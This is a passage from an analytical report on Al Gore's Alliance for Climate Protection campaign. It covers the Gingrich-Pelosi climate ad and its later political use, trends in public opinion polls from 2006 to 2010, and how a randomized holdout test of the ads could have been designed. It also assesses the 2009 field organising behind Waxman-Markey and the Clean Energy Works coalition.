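Gingrich seemed happy with the spot at first. During an Associated Press interview that April, Gore called to thank him for it, and Gingrich was beaming when he hung up, according to a report reposted in American Power's *Gingrich Teams with Pelosi on Climate* (2008). But conservatives were already criticising him, and his position soon hardened. Jackson (2011) collected his statements for FactCheck.org in *Gingrich On Climate Change*. The table sets some of them beside the dates when the spot aired.

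| Date | What Gingrich did |
|---|---|
| February 2007 | Says he would "strongly support" mandatory caps with trading, if they came with tax incentives |
| April 2007 | Agrees in a debate with Kerry that the country should act urgently |
| 17 April 2008 | The spot with Pelosi begins to air |
| 22 April 2008 | Tells supporters there is no conclusive proof of global warming, or that humans are at its centre |
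| 5 May 2008 | Attacks the Lieberman-Warner bill as costly big government |
| 6 May 2008 | The Alliance airs the spot again |
| April 2009 | Testifies against the House bill, but says he would look at a cap covering the 2,000 most polluting sites |
| December 2011 | Says he has "never favored cap-and-trade" |

Gingrich came out against the main climate bill in Congress while the Alliance was still paying to show him calling for action. About a month after the spot began to air, his political group, American Solutions for Winning the Future, started a campaign for oil drilling under the slogan "Drill Here, Drill Now, Pay Less". Davis reports that the campaign aimed to block Lieberman-Warner. The group later fought the House bill in what Mother Jones called "an all-out assault". Large energy companies increased their donations to him after he changed his stance, according to Democracy Now!'s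 *Energy Industry Rewarded Gingrich After Shift on Climate Change* (2011). That timing does not show that the money changed his mind.

The election commission's lawyers agreed with Judicial Watch that the spot was an illegal contribution to Pelosi's campaign, because she had helped shape it and it aired in her district within 90 days of her primary. Her lawyer replied that the ad had placed her beside a man her Democratic voters detested. The commissioners dismissed the case in April 2009. Their explanation, *Statement of Reasons* (Walther, Petersen and colleagues), called the matter a low priority but did not clear the Alliance of breaking the rule. The Alliance would have avoided the problem by using a Speaker who was not on a ballot or by waiting until after the 3 June primary.

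### The spot as a weapon

By late 2011 Gingrich was a leading candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, and his rivals were using the video against him. Ron Paul's campaign included footage of the couch in an online advertisement on 30 November. Mitt Romney's campaign created a website called NewtandNancy.com. In December, a group that supported Romney said in a television advertisement in Iowa and Florida that Gingrich had "teamed with Nancy Pelosi and Al Gore on global warming". The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim true (Moorhead, 2011, *Attack ad says Newt Gingrich aligned with Dems on global warming*). A group supporting Rick Perry, another candidate, made a similar charge.

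Michele Bachmann's campaign went further in *"Newt Romney" on Global Warming and Cap-and-Trade* (2011), which described the couch spot as part of a campaign "in support of cap-and-trade". Gingrich's staff had spent weeks keeping any such support out of the script. The vague wording left the Alliance with no commitment it could hold Gingrich to, and it did not protect him from this attack.

Gingrich called the spot "the dumbest single thing" he had done in recent years. When someone at a Fox News forum asked whether he meant bad politics or bad policy, he said the trouble was mainly Pelosi, who had become "so radioactive" that conservatives who saw them together never heard his message. He was defending himself to Republican voters, so he had a reason to blame her instead of the policy. *Newt Gingrich Doubts Global Warming* (Johnson, 2011) pointed out that by then he was also saying nobody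 knew whether humans were warming the planet, although he had co-sponsored a 1989 bill that said they were. Gore said he was still grateful to Gingrich for doing the advertisement and sorry that Gingrich had changed his position.

The attacks probably hurt future climate campaigns more than this one, which had already ended. Any Republican invited by an environmental group to appear with a Democrat could now see how a rival might use the footage.

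### What a bipartisan messenger has to do

The case for using someone like Gingrich depends on three conditions. Voters in the messenger's party must trust the messenger. At least some of the party's leaders must share the messenger's position, because otherwise voters will hear a contrary elite cue, a signal from their leaders or trusted media about which side to take. And the messenger must keep to the position when others in the party object.

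Gingrich seemed to be someone Republicans would trust. He had led them to their House majority in 1994, and enough of them still liked him in 2011 to make him a front-runner for the presidential nomination. But people can trust a politician in general and still not follow him on a subject where he seems to have joined the other side. If his own account is right, sitting next to Pelosi lost him the trust that made him worth recruiting. Pairing them made the advertisement memorable but may also have made it less persuasive to Republicans.

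Republican leaders were divided on limiting emissions. John McCain had sponsored legislation to cap them, while President Bush rejected mandatory limits. A Republican who spoke in favour of a cap in early 2008 would have had some support at the top of the party. The Alliance recruited Gingrich, but he did not speak in favour of a cap, and Time wrote in 2008 that he did not really support the campaign's goals.

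Inconsistency was Gingrich's earliest and clearest failing as a messenger. He attacked the Lieberman-Warner bill in May 2008, when he was not running for anything, so the 2012 primary does not explain it. Either criticism from conservative supporters was enough to change his position, or he had never favoured that kind of bill. The Alliance might have found out which by asking him, before filming, whether he would support the bill then before the Senate.

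Experiments suggest the general idea behind the pairs was sound. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change*, gave Americans statements affirming the scientific consensus and varied the speaker's party. Republican speakers, who appeared to be speaking against their party's interest, were the most persuasive.

*Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the approach outside the laboratory. The campaign ran online videos for a month in two competitive congressional districts, using messengers likely to appeal to Republicans, including a former Republican congressman. Surveys of 1,600 people found that it increased by several percentage points Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, caused by humans and harmful. If the gain was five points and a third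 of adults in a district were Republicans, opinion across the district would rise by a little under two points. That is useful for a month's advertising, but people who accept that climate change is real may still not support a bill to address it.

Both studies used Republicans speaking for themselves, so they are better evidence for using a Republican messenger than for pairing one with a prominent Democrat, as the couch ad did. In an older experiment, *Party over Policy*, Cohen (2003) asked students to judge either a generous or a harsh welfare plan. Those who learned which party backed the plan mostly followed their own party, whatever the plan contained. One former Speaker could not signal to Republicans that their party backed climate action if its current leaders were signaling the opposite.

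### Did the pairs make sense in 2008?

In the Alliance's defence, the pairs made sense when it chose them. McCain was about to become the Republican nominee and backed a cap on emissions. Gingrich had said a year earlier that he would strongly support a cap under the right conditions. Had McCain won, a Republican president might have been asking for a climate bill in 2009, and the advertisements would have looked like good preparation. Those with Pelosi and Gingrich also cost only about a tenth of that phase's budget, so the campaign did not depend on them.

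This is a fair defence of asking Gingrich in February. It is weaker by April, when his staff had refused to let him say the country needed new laws. The Alliance existed to change the laws, and McCain's support for a cap did not mean Gingrich supported one. McCain himself had not endorsed the bill due for a Senate vote in June. The Alliance could have gone back to its list of possible pairs in April.

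John Warner of Virginia, a Republican whose name was on the Senate bill, would have held his position. He was retiring and would not face another primary. He was less famous than Gingrich and would have attracted less attention. An advertisement in which he called for his own bill to pass would also have counted towards the Alliance's small lobbying allowance, though the affiliated 501(c)(4) could have paid for it instead.

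## Measuring whether public opinion moved

All the main poll series show that Americans became less worried about global warming, and less sure that it was happening, while the Alliance was advertising. This does not prove that the advertisements failed, because a recession, a partisan fight and a scandal about climate scientists happened in the same years.

### The polls from 2006 to 2010

Each March, the polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 adults how much they "personally worry" about global warming, with four possible answers from "a great deal" to "not at all". The share who worried a great deal rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in 2007, according to The Journalist's Resource, and Gallup (2007) described that as the highest level it had recorded. The share was slightly lower in 2008, then fell to 34 percent in 2009 and 28 percent in 2010.

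Pew Research Center asked Americans whether there was "solid evidence" that the earth's average temperature had been rising over the past few decades. Pew's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* (2009) reports that 77 percent said yes in August 2006 and January 2007. The figure was 71 percent in late April 2008, three weeks after the first We advertisement, and 57 percent in a poll that ended on 4 October 2009. The share of all adults who saw warming and blamed human activity held at 47 percent until April 2008, then dropped to 36 percent by October 2009.

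Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities ran a third series of polls, which asked whether global warming was happening. IEMA's *Americans cooling on climate change, survey says* (2010) reports that the share who said it was fell from 71 percent in October 2008 to 57 percent at the turn of 2010. The second poll surveyed 1,001 adults between 24 December 2009 and 3 January 2010, according to George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2010). The share rose to 61 percent later in 2010, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists.

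Gallup also asked when the effects of global warming would begin. *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows*, written for Gallup by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, notes that Republicans and Democrats were equally likely in 1997 to say the effects had already begun. By 2008 the parties were 35 points apart. The table shows the results by party for this question and for four questions from Pew. The later Gallup figures come from *Conservatives' Doubts About Global Warming Grow* (2010).

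| Question | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid evidence of warming (Pew Research Center, April 2008 to October 2009) | 71% to 57% | 83% to 75% | 75% to 53% | 49% to 35% |
| A very serious problem (same polls) | 44% to 35% | 57% to 49% | 46% to 33% | 22% to 14% |
| Effects have already begun (Gallup, 2008 to 2010) | 61% to 50% | 76% to 66% | 56% in 2010 | 41% to 31% |
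| Should be a top priority for the president and Congress (Pew, January 2008 to January 2009) | 35% to 30% | 45% in 2009 | 25% in 2009 | 16% in 2009 |
| Favour limits on carbon emissions (Pew, October 2009) | 50% | 58% | 51% | 36% |

In Pew's polls, belief in warming fell most among independents, by 22 points, which is bad news for a campaign aimed at people without a fixed view. Among young adults, however, Gallup found no decline in the belief that the effects had begun, and in Pew's polls the share of adults under 30 who called the problem very serious rose from 41 to 46 percent. That rise may be due to chance, since Pew's later poll included only 197 people of that age.

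Zoi had wanted climate to become a top-three voting issue. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2009) reports that it ranked tenth of 11 national issues in the Yale and George Mason survey of autumn 2008. In January 2009 it came last among the 20 priorities on Pew's list. Both surveys took place during a financial crisis, but climate had ranked near the bottom before the crisis too.

### Support for a cap that few people had heard of

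Belief in warming fell further than support for doing something about it. In October 2009 Pew found that half of adults favoured limiting carbon dioxide emissions and making companies pay for them, "even if it may mean higher energy prices", while 39 percent were against. Even among people who saw no solid evidence of warming, 31 percent favoured the limits. Moderate and liberal Republicans backed them by 51 percent to 32, though that group had only about 107 respondents.

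Most of these people did not know Congress was working on such a law. The House had passed Waxman-Markey three months earlier, yet 55 percent told Pew they had heard nothing at all about cap and trade, and only 14 percent had heard a lot. In a separate Pew quiz, 23 percent correctly placed cap and trade under energy and the environment, while 29 percent chose health care, banking reform or unemployment. In a 2009 Rasmussen poll, 24 percent knew what the term meant.

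Even those figures are probably too high, because some people guess right. If the 29 percent who chose one of Pew's three wrong answers were guessing, then about another 10 percent would have guessed correctly. That leaves about 13 percent who knew the answer, close to the 14 percent who said they had heard a lot.

People who had heard a lot about cap and trade opposed the limits by two to one, but they were also more likely to be conservative. Among conservative Republicans, 28 percent had heard a lot, compared with 8 percent of Democrats. Some had no doubt followed the news because they already opposed the idea. Still, eighteen months after Gore launched the campaign, the bill's natural opponents had heard more about it than its natural supporters had. The Alliance's advertisements had asked people to support clean energy and mostly had not mentioned the cap.

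It was possible to describe the bill in a way that people liked. In January 2010, majorities in both parties supported returning cap-and-trade revenue to households to offset higher energy costs (*According to new survey, Americans support strong climate, energy policies*, 2010).

### Why the fall does not show that the advertisements failed

Pew recorded a 14-point fall in belief in warming. That could have happened if the advertisements raised belief by two points while everything else lowered it by 16, if they had no effect, or if they annoyed people and lowered belief slightly. The polls make a very large benefit unlikely, since other causes would then have had to lower belief by an implausible amount, but a small benefit remains possible.

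Other factors may also have contributed to the decline. The recession began around the end of 2007 and deepened sharply in the autumn of 2008. Republican leaders made offshore drilling their main energy policy during the 2008 campaign and then opposed almost everything that President Obama supported, as a Progressive Policy Institute commentary noted. Opponents of the bill ran their own advertising, including $31 million worth from the coal coalition in 2009. Gallup's *In U.S., Concerns About Global Warming Stable at Lower Levels* (2011) called the reasons for the decline "not obvious" and suggested that Americans may worry less about the environment when a Democrat is president.

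In November 2009 emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia in Britain leaked, and sceptics claimed they showed researchers manipulating data. Pew had finished its interviews about six weeks earlier, so the emails could not have caused any of the 14-point fall it found. They may have contributed to later falls. Trust in scientists fell from 83 to 74 percent between the two Yale and George Mason polls, and Gallup's *Americans' Global Warming Concerns Continue to Drop* (2010) found that the share of people who thought most scientists believed in global warming had fallen 13 points in two years.

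In *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013), the political scientist Deborah Guber plotted Gallup's measure of worry about global warming, air pollution and water pollution from 1989 to 2010. The three lines rise and fall together, including in the slump after 2007. Neither the leaked climate emails nor Gore's campaign was about water pollution, so the shared part of the decline probably came from something broader, such as the economy or the mood of national politics. A backlash against the We campaign is therefore a poor explanation for most of that shared decline.

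### Attempts to separate the causes

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to measure how much each influence mattered. The sociologists combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of concern. According to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a summary from Ohio State University, the surveys covered 84,086 respondents and used 14 different questions from six polling organisations. The index roughly represents the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. It stood between 41 and 45 until 2005, peaked at about 53 in the third quarter of 2007, and was below 45 again by the end of 2008. The decline began at least six months before the first We advertisement.

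The researchers then tested how closely the index followed changes in the weather, scientific publications, news coverage, advocacy, the behaviour of politicians, and the economy. Their main results were these:

- Politicians mattered most. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress issued statements calling for action, and it fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills.
- The economy came second. Higher unemployment went with lower concern, and economic growth with higher concern.
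- More news coverage went with more concern. Coverage accounted for almost half of the variation in the index, according to Romm, in *"Exciting" Public Opinion Study Debunks Claim Al Gore Polarized the Climate Debate*, but the amount of coverage depended largely on what politicians and advocates were saying.
- Major scientific reports went with a rise of about 2.5 points, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. An article in a popular science magazine went with a rise of 0.2 points.
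- Extreme weather had no detectable effect on national opinion.

Together these factors explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in concern, according to Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013). The researchers concluded that communication had "short lived" effects and doubted that persuading individuals would have much impact.

Gore planned to rouse the public so that it would put pressure on politicians. If Brulle's study is right, he had the order partly backwards, because it found that politicians moved public opinion. Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, two critics of the environmental movement, thought Gore had probably affected elite opinion a good deal more than public opinion, as they wrote in an essay reprinted by Common Dreams (2009). That might still have been useful, since elites vote on bills and, by Brulle's account, the public follows them.

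But the study offers little evidence about advertising, because it did not measure any. It measured advocacy by counting stories in environmental and conservative magazines and mentions of "An Inconvenient Truth" in The New York Times. More mentions of the film were associated with higher concern, and Brulle said in an interview that the news coverage had mattered, not the number of people who went to see it. Because the study has no figure for airtime, a donor can't use it to judge whether seeking news coverage works better than buying ads. The study also left out cable news, where the spot with Pelosi and Gingrich mostly ran.

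The statistics should also be read with some caution. Nine years contain only 36 quarters, and the researchers had about 20 measures to try against them, so a close fit is less impressive than it sounds. The influence could also run the other way, with Republicans feeling freer to vote against climate bills once their voters had stopped worrying. Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher at Stanford who generally praised the work, told Romm that the index combined questions about quite different things, such as personal risk and harm to the country. He also warned that its small ups and downs were not statistically significant.

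That warning applies to the spring of 2009, when the index rose briefly, although the rise may not have been real. The researchers linked it to Democratic statements during the House debate on Waxman-Markey. Repower America was advertising for clean energy at the same time, and there is about as much evidence for crediting the Alliance's advertisements.

Other evidence supports the two main findings. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more sceptical than other conservatives about climate change, but not about evolution. This fits the idea that they were taking cues from elites. Tesler found the same pattern over time, across countries and in an experiment. On the economy, *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions* (2017) used data on individuals from 2006 to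 2014 and found that exposure to economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny that humans were changing the climate.

### Whether Gore divided the public

Guber raised a more worrying possibility for the Alliance, that informing people divides them. In Gallup's 2010 data, Democrats who said they understood global warming well were more worried than other Democrats, while Republicans who said the same were less worried than other Republicans. Guber concluded that efforts that depend on awareness leading to concern, such as the We campaign's website, might "fall flat".

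That conclusion goes further than the data. People rated their own understanding, and a conservative who has just heard several radio hosts call warming a hoax may report understanding it very well. Gallup found that the share of conservatives who claimed to understand the issue very well had grown since 2008. Some of the pattern is therefore probably due to doubters becoming more confident, rather than informed people becoming doubters. Guber's evidence for the overall trend is stronger. On an 18-point scale of environmental worry, the predicted gap between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat grew from 1.0 points in 1990 to 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

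Whether Gore contributed to the partisan divide on climate is disputed. Romm, a climate blogger, argued that Gore's film and the We campaign had, if anything, briefly narrowed the divide. Brulle told him that the 2012 study should end the idea that Gore had caused the divide. In response, the Breakthrough Institute's *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014) cited Gallup and Pew polls that both showed the parties moving apart in the two years after the film.

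Pew's figures can support either side of the argument over whether the campaign widened the partisan divide, depending on the starting date. The gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who saw solid evidence of warming was 32 points in August 2006, 24 in January 2007, 34 in April 2008 and 40 in October 2009. On Gallup's question about whether the effects had begun, the gap was 35 points in both 2008 and 2010. Brulle's study cannot settle the matter because its index does not track the parties separately. The parties had clearly moved apart before the We campaign began, so the campaign did not start the divide, but whether it added a point or two is unknown.

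### What the Alliance counted

No evaluation done or commissioned by the Alliance is public. The figures it did publish were counts of activity: how many people had joined, how many had sent a complaint to ABC and how many volunteers Gore had trained.

Counts of members and views cannot show what people would have thought or done without the campaign. They are still useful for other purposes. A drop in the number of people opening emails can show that a list is going stale, and letters are worth counting if the aim is to send letters.

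The Alliance's 2.5 million members made up about 1 percent of American adults. Even if the campaign had newly persuaded every one of them, national opinion would have moved by about one point. Gallup's annual polls could not have detected a change that small, because their margin of error is 4 points for a single poll and can be almost 6 for the change between two polls.

Surveys taken just before and after a campaign better isolate its effect. For *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming*, Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) interviewed national samples immediately before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for the Kyoto climate treaty. According to Guber, they found little overall change, but the two parties' supporters had moved apart. The short interval between surveys left less time for a recession or an election to affect the results. But the study could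 not separate the effect of the administration's campaign from that of its opponents' reply, because everyone in the country was exposed to both.

### The test the Alliance could have run

A holdout test solves this problem by choosing at random who does not see the advertisements. For television, the practical unit is the media market, the area that a group of local stations serves. The Alliance could have listed markets, advertised in a randomly chosen half of them, and surveyed people in both halves afterwards. The recession, the leaked emails and Republican leaders' statements would have reached both groups. Any difference too large to be chance would then have come from the advertisements.

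The main difficulty is that a worthwhile change in opinion can be small. Suppose 30 percent of adults call global warming an urgent problem, and the Alliance wants to know whether its advertisements can raise that to 32 percent. That gain would be worth having, since 2 percent of 230 million adults is 4.6 million people. If the $145.5 million the campaign spent had produced it, the cost would have been about $32 per person persuaded.

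The number of interviews needed in each group, if people were assigned one by one, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share without the advertisements, 0.30, and p₂ is the share with them, 0.32. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect when there is none to 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a two-point effect if there is one, at 80 percent. The result is 7.84 × 0.4276 ÷ 0.0004, or about 8,400 interviews per group.

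Assigning whole markets raises the number, because people in the same market resemble each other. They share local news, weather and employers, so the four-hundredth interview in Pittsburgh adds less than the first interview in Tucson. The adjustment multiplies n by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of interviews per market and ρ is the intra-market correlation, which measures how alike people in a market are. With 400 interviews per market and a correlation of 0.005, the multiplier is 1 + 399 × 0.005, or about 3, so even a correlation this small triples the cost of the survey. Each group then needs about 25,100 interviews, which means 63 markets.

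The whole test would require 126 of the country's 210 or so television markets and about 50,400 interviews. If each interview cost $20, the survey would cost about $1 million, which is less than 1 percent of what the campaign spent over three years and slightly less than it spent on the Pelosi and Gingrich advertisement.

Interviewing more people in fewer markets would not have helped much, because under these assumptions the Alliance would have needed at least 42 markets per group even with unlimited interviews. To detect a larger effect, such as a rise from 30 to 35 percent, it would have needed only about 11 markets per group, plus a few more to be safe. A small pilot could therefore have shown early whether the advertisements had a large effect, though it would probably have missed a modest one.

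For the test, the Alliance would have had to buy airtime from local stations, because a spot on network television reaches the whole country. Buying locally is more work and can cost more per viewer. News coverage of the launch would still have reached everyone, so the test would have measured what the money bought, which is the effect of the advertisements on top of that publicity.

The Alliance could have withheld advertisements from half the markets without giving up on them, by starting in one half and moving to the other two months later. It raised less than it had hoped and could not afford heavy advertising everywhere anyway.

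There was already a precedent from early 2006, when the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let political scientists choose at random when its television advertisements would start in different markets and how heavily they would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports that daily surveys of voters showed a strong effect on support for Perry, but the effect soon disappeared.

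### How large the effects are and how long they last

Tests of climate messages since then have also found modest gains. A month of online videos aimed at Republicans in two congressional districts raised their acceptance of climate science by several points. That is a good result for advertising, but the videos targeted a specific audience and used messengers chosen to suit it, so a general national campaign would probably have a smaller effect.

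The gains can fade quickly. *Time and Skeptical Opinion Content Erode the Effects of Science Coverage on Climate Beliefs and Attitudes* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) reports an experiment that randomly assigned Americans to read different articles over several rounds of surveys. Accurate science coverage improved people's beliefs at first, but the improvement faded in later rounds, and reading sceptical opinion articles also weakened it. The experiment used articles rather than advertisements, but the Alliance's audience was in a similar position because it heard from the other side between commercials.

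How quickly a gain in support fades matters a great deal for the budget. If a two-point gain halves every week, only a quarter of a point is left after three weeks. If it halves every six months, one point is left after half a year. Advertisements whose effect fades within weeks are worth buying only just before a decision, while those with a longer effect can build support in advance. A holdout test can measure how quickly the gain fades if the surveys continue for a few months after the advertisements stop and the comparison markets go without advertisements during that time.

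The Alliance spent the most in 2008, when no climate bill was close to passing, and less in 2009 and 2010, when the House and Senate were deciding whether to pass one. If the effects of its advertisements faded as quickly as those in Texas, most of the effect of the 2008 advertisements was gone by the time the House voted.

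## Turning an audience into pressure on Congress

Advertisements that change opinion for only a few weeks can still help a bill if the campaign uses those weeks to get people to act. In October 2009, half of American adults favoured limits on carbon emissions, or about 260,000 people in an average congressional district. A representative who votes against a climate bill will never hear from most of them. Two hundred constituents who phone the office, ask for a meeting and get in touch again after the vote are harder to ignore, because they seem likely to remember how the representative voted at the next election.

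Getting from the 260,000 to the 200 takes several steps. The campaign needs a list of supporters with addresses, to match each person to a district. It needs volunteers who live there, since legislators have little reason to care what people outside their districts think. The volunteers must know which legislator to approach and what to ask for, such as a yes vote in committee on a particular day. They also have to keep asking, because an office can wait out a single burst of calls, and a bill that clears a committee must still pass the House and then the Senate.

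Most people on an email list never go on to call Congress. The Alliance had 2.3 million email addresses in May 2009, or about 5,300 per congressional district. If 1 percent of those people called when asked, their representative would get 53 calls. Five volunteers who each persuaded ten neighbours to call would add another 50, which is the basic case for spending money on organisers.

### The Alliance moves into the field

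The Alliance made this change in the spring of 2009. Maggie Fox, who took over in March, came from America Votes, a coalition of progressive groups that coordinates voter turnout drives in swing states. Grist reported that she brought in a consultant, Steve Hildebrand, who had been deputy national director of Obama's presidential campaign. Steve Bouchard, who had worked on two Democratic presidential campaigns, managed the new effort. The research director, Brian Rogers, had been John McCain's spokesman.

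The paid staff grew from 20 people at the start of the year to 120 by late May. The new employees included 16 state directors and 55 regional field organisers. They worked in 28 states and concentrated on the districts of undecided representatives in the Midwest and South. According to Bartosiewicz and Miley, the campaign and field staff later reached 240 for the Senate effort.

Staff had daily targets for phone calls, letters to newspapers and press events. They encouraged volunteers to hold meetings, explain why the bill mattered and put different people in charge of the phone bank, letter writing, the schedule, the press and contact with local groups. Gore's slideshow group, The Climate Project, gave its 1,200 American volunteers a new version of the talk that covered changing laws as well as replacing light bulbs.

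Fox said that in the weeks before the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted on Waxman-Markey, the network sent 20,000 letters to 960 newspapers in key districts. The Alliance also held more than 30 town hall meetings in committee members' districts and planned about 30 more for the following recess. The letters averaged about 21 per newspaper, enough for an editor to notice, but Fox was counting letters sent, and only printed letters could reach other voters.

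The operation was small for the area it covered. It had 71 directors and organisers in 28 states, or two or three per state, whereas Obama's 2008 campaign had more than 2,500 in the field. During one "National Mobilization Weekend", the Alliance's volunteers made more than 12,000 door-to-door stops, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Org Goes Door-to-Door For Clean Energy Education*. That averages about 28 stops per congressional district.

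Despite the new field staff, the Alliance and its lobbying arm devoted between 59 and 71 percent of their 2009 spending to advertising. More than half of that year's advertising, $18.8 million, ran while the House was drafting its bill, according to Bartosiewicz and Miley. In 2010, with the Senate still to act, the Alliance spent less than $2 million on advertising.

The organisers kept their request simple and did not want volunteers to discuss how deep emissions cuts should be or how much power should come from renewable sources. Fox summed up the goal as "Bold climate action this year", which then meant supporting Waxman-Markey even if it was flawed. Hildebrand applied a lesson from the Obama campaign, that volunteers need encouragement and a mission more than instruction.

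A simple request is easy to repeat, and it kept volunteers from arguing among themselves about a bill that many environmentalists thought was too weak. But an election campaign can be vague about policy because its volunteers are asking people to vote for a person on a known date. Waxman-Markey, by contrast, grew to more than a thousand pages and changed until the day it passed. Opponents told voters that it would cost each household up to $3,100 a year. Democrats disputed that figure, but a volunteer who knew only the slogan could not explain why to a worried neighbour.

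### Ten votes out of fourteen

The committee approved the bill on 21 May 2009 by 33 votes to 25. The Alliance had run advertisements urging 14 undecided committee members to support it, and 10 of them did. Grist treated this as a sign that the new approach was already working.

That depends on how the 14 would have voted without the campaign. The table works through three possibilities, assuming that each member decides independently.

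| Chance that each member votes yes without the campaign | Expected yes votes without it | Votes the campaign might have added | Chance of ten or more yes votes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 9% |
| 60% | 8.4 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 70% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 58% |

Ten yes votes would be mildly impressive if the members really were evenly split, but unsurprising if they were already leaning towards yes.

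They were probably leaning that way by the time they voted, because the committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, had spent weeks bargaining for their support. He met individual companies to settle how many permits their industries would get, and the bill gave away 85 percent of the permits, mostly to electric utilities. The free permits addressed the main worry of a member from a coal-burning district. Around the time of the vote, Obama also invited 36 House Democrats to the White House and asked them to back the bill.

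The campaign could have changed the outcome only by supplying at least four of the ten votes, since losing three would still have left a majority of 30 to 28. That is possible but unlikely, given all the other pressures in the same direction. The Alliance's field campaign had begun only weeks before.

The full House vote in June was closer, so a small effect would have mattered more. But any effect is even harder to isolate there, because Obama phoned undecided members for days and took some aside at a White House picnic the evening before the vote. The Alliance could have made its claim easier to check by recording, before the advertisements ran, how it expected each of the 14 to vote. With so few legislators, this would still have been weak evidence, but it would have shown whether any of the ten had started out as a likely no.

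### The August recess

After the House vote, the environmental groups went home to celebrate over the Fourth of July weekend. Opponents began organising almost at once. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement against taxes and big government, sent people to the public meetings members of Congress hold in their districts during the summer recess. Tea Party activists called representatives who had voted for the bill "cap and traitors". Bob Bingaman, the Sierra Club's national organising director, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the other side "really dominated public discourse on climate" for a couple of months.

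Supporters were much less visible. Chris Miller, who advised Harry Reid on energy, remembered wondering that summer, "Where are all the college students?" There were several reasons for their absence:

- The groups had not expected the backlash and had no Senate campaign ready.
- Barbara Boxer, who chaired the Senate's environment committee, had put off work on the bill until after the recess, so volunteers had no vote to organise around.
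- Many of the most committed activists disliked the bill. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had come out against it because of the free permits.
- People who supported climate action in general had little personal reason to spend an evening defending a permit system that few of them had heard of.

The Environmental Defense Fund made matters worse that August by advertising on Craigslist for "progressive activists" at $90 a day. Critics accused it of faking grassroots support.

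The Alliance had run dozens of town halls in the spring, but with audiences it had invited. In August, legislators held the meetings and anyone could attend. A representative facing an angry room learns which side cares enough to turn up, and a friendly event across town the month before does little to change that impression.

Less of the anger was about climate than it might seem. *Green Groups Open 'Climate War Room'* (Allen and Vandehei, 2009) reported that health care took up most of the attention that month, and suggested that climate advocates owed the health reformers "a hearty thanks" for it. Supporters of the climate bill were showing senators a new poll that suggested a yes vote was less risky than opponents claimed. Allen and Vandehei replied that a poll could not account for a sustained public attack, and asked whether the results would hold up through a month of people shouting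 about energy bills. Their point applies to the whole campaign, since a poll gives equal weight to people who will act on their opinion and people who will not.

### Clean Energy Works

The environmental groups' main response was Clean Energy Works, a coalition formed to build support for a Senate bill. It went public in early September 2009, more than two months after the House vote. Its director, Paul Tewes, had run Obama's campaign in Iowa. The coalition started with 63 member groups and organisers in 28 states, according to Facing South's *Broad coalition comes together to press for climate action* (2009). The groups had more than 12 million people between them, according to *Clean Energy Works*, an Environmental Defense Fund statement (Stein, 2009). At its peak the coalition had 80 groups, 200 field organisers and more than 45 staff in a Washington "war room", according to *Climate Lobbying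 Group Shuts Down After Senate Bill Stalls* (Samuelsohn, 2010).

It launched its first advertisements on the night of Obama's televised speech on health care, asking viewers to lobby their legislators for action on global warming (Mulkern, 2009, *New Ad Campaign Promotes Climate Legislation*). It planned to bring 100 military veterans to Washington to lobby that month, and later sent veterans around the country by bus to argue that the bill would make the United States safer.

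The coalition's slogan promised more jobs, less pollution and greater security. David Di Martino, the coalition's former communications director, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that its jobs figure, 1.9 million, was "a number cobbled together from a number of reports". By the autumn, the coalition's own polling had led it to put national security first.

Accounts of its advertising spending differ widely. In *Naming the Problem*, a study of why the climate bill failed and health reform passed, Skocpol (2013) says it spent about $50 million on mass advertising. Nisbet cites a news report from the spring of 2010 that it had spent $3 million on advertising in recent months.

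Tewes's figures probably explain most of the gap. He told Bartosiewicz and Miley that Clean Energy Works received as much as $50 million and spent about 60 percent of it on media, mainly television. That implies up to $30 million for advertising, so Skocpol seems to have mistaken the whole budget for the advertising budget. The $3 million figure covers only a few months, so it could also be correct if the coalition did most of its advertising in the autumn of 2009. The best estimate is therefore below $30 million, though it relies on Tewes's recollection alone.

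Fielding two hundred organisers was a serious effort, but they had to start from scratch in places where opponents had been active all summer. Phil Radford of Greenpeace called the approach "very grass-tops", meaning it recruited prominent local figures instead of ordinary residents. The length of the fight also hurt the coalition, which Carl Pope, who led the Sierra Club until early 2010, said "was designed for a sprint" and got a marathon.

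A cheaper network already existed in 1Sky, a climate coalition founded in 2007. It had 643 partner groups at its peak and had deployed some 2,300 volunteers in 29 states within two years. It took in about $5 million over three years, a tenth of what Clean Energy Works may have received. Its co-founder Betsy Taylor said a funder told her in early 2009, "I don't believe grassroots make any difference."

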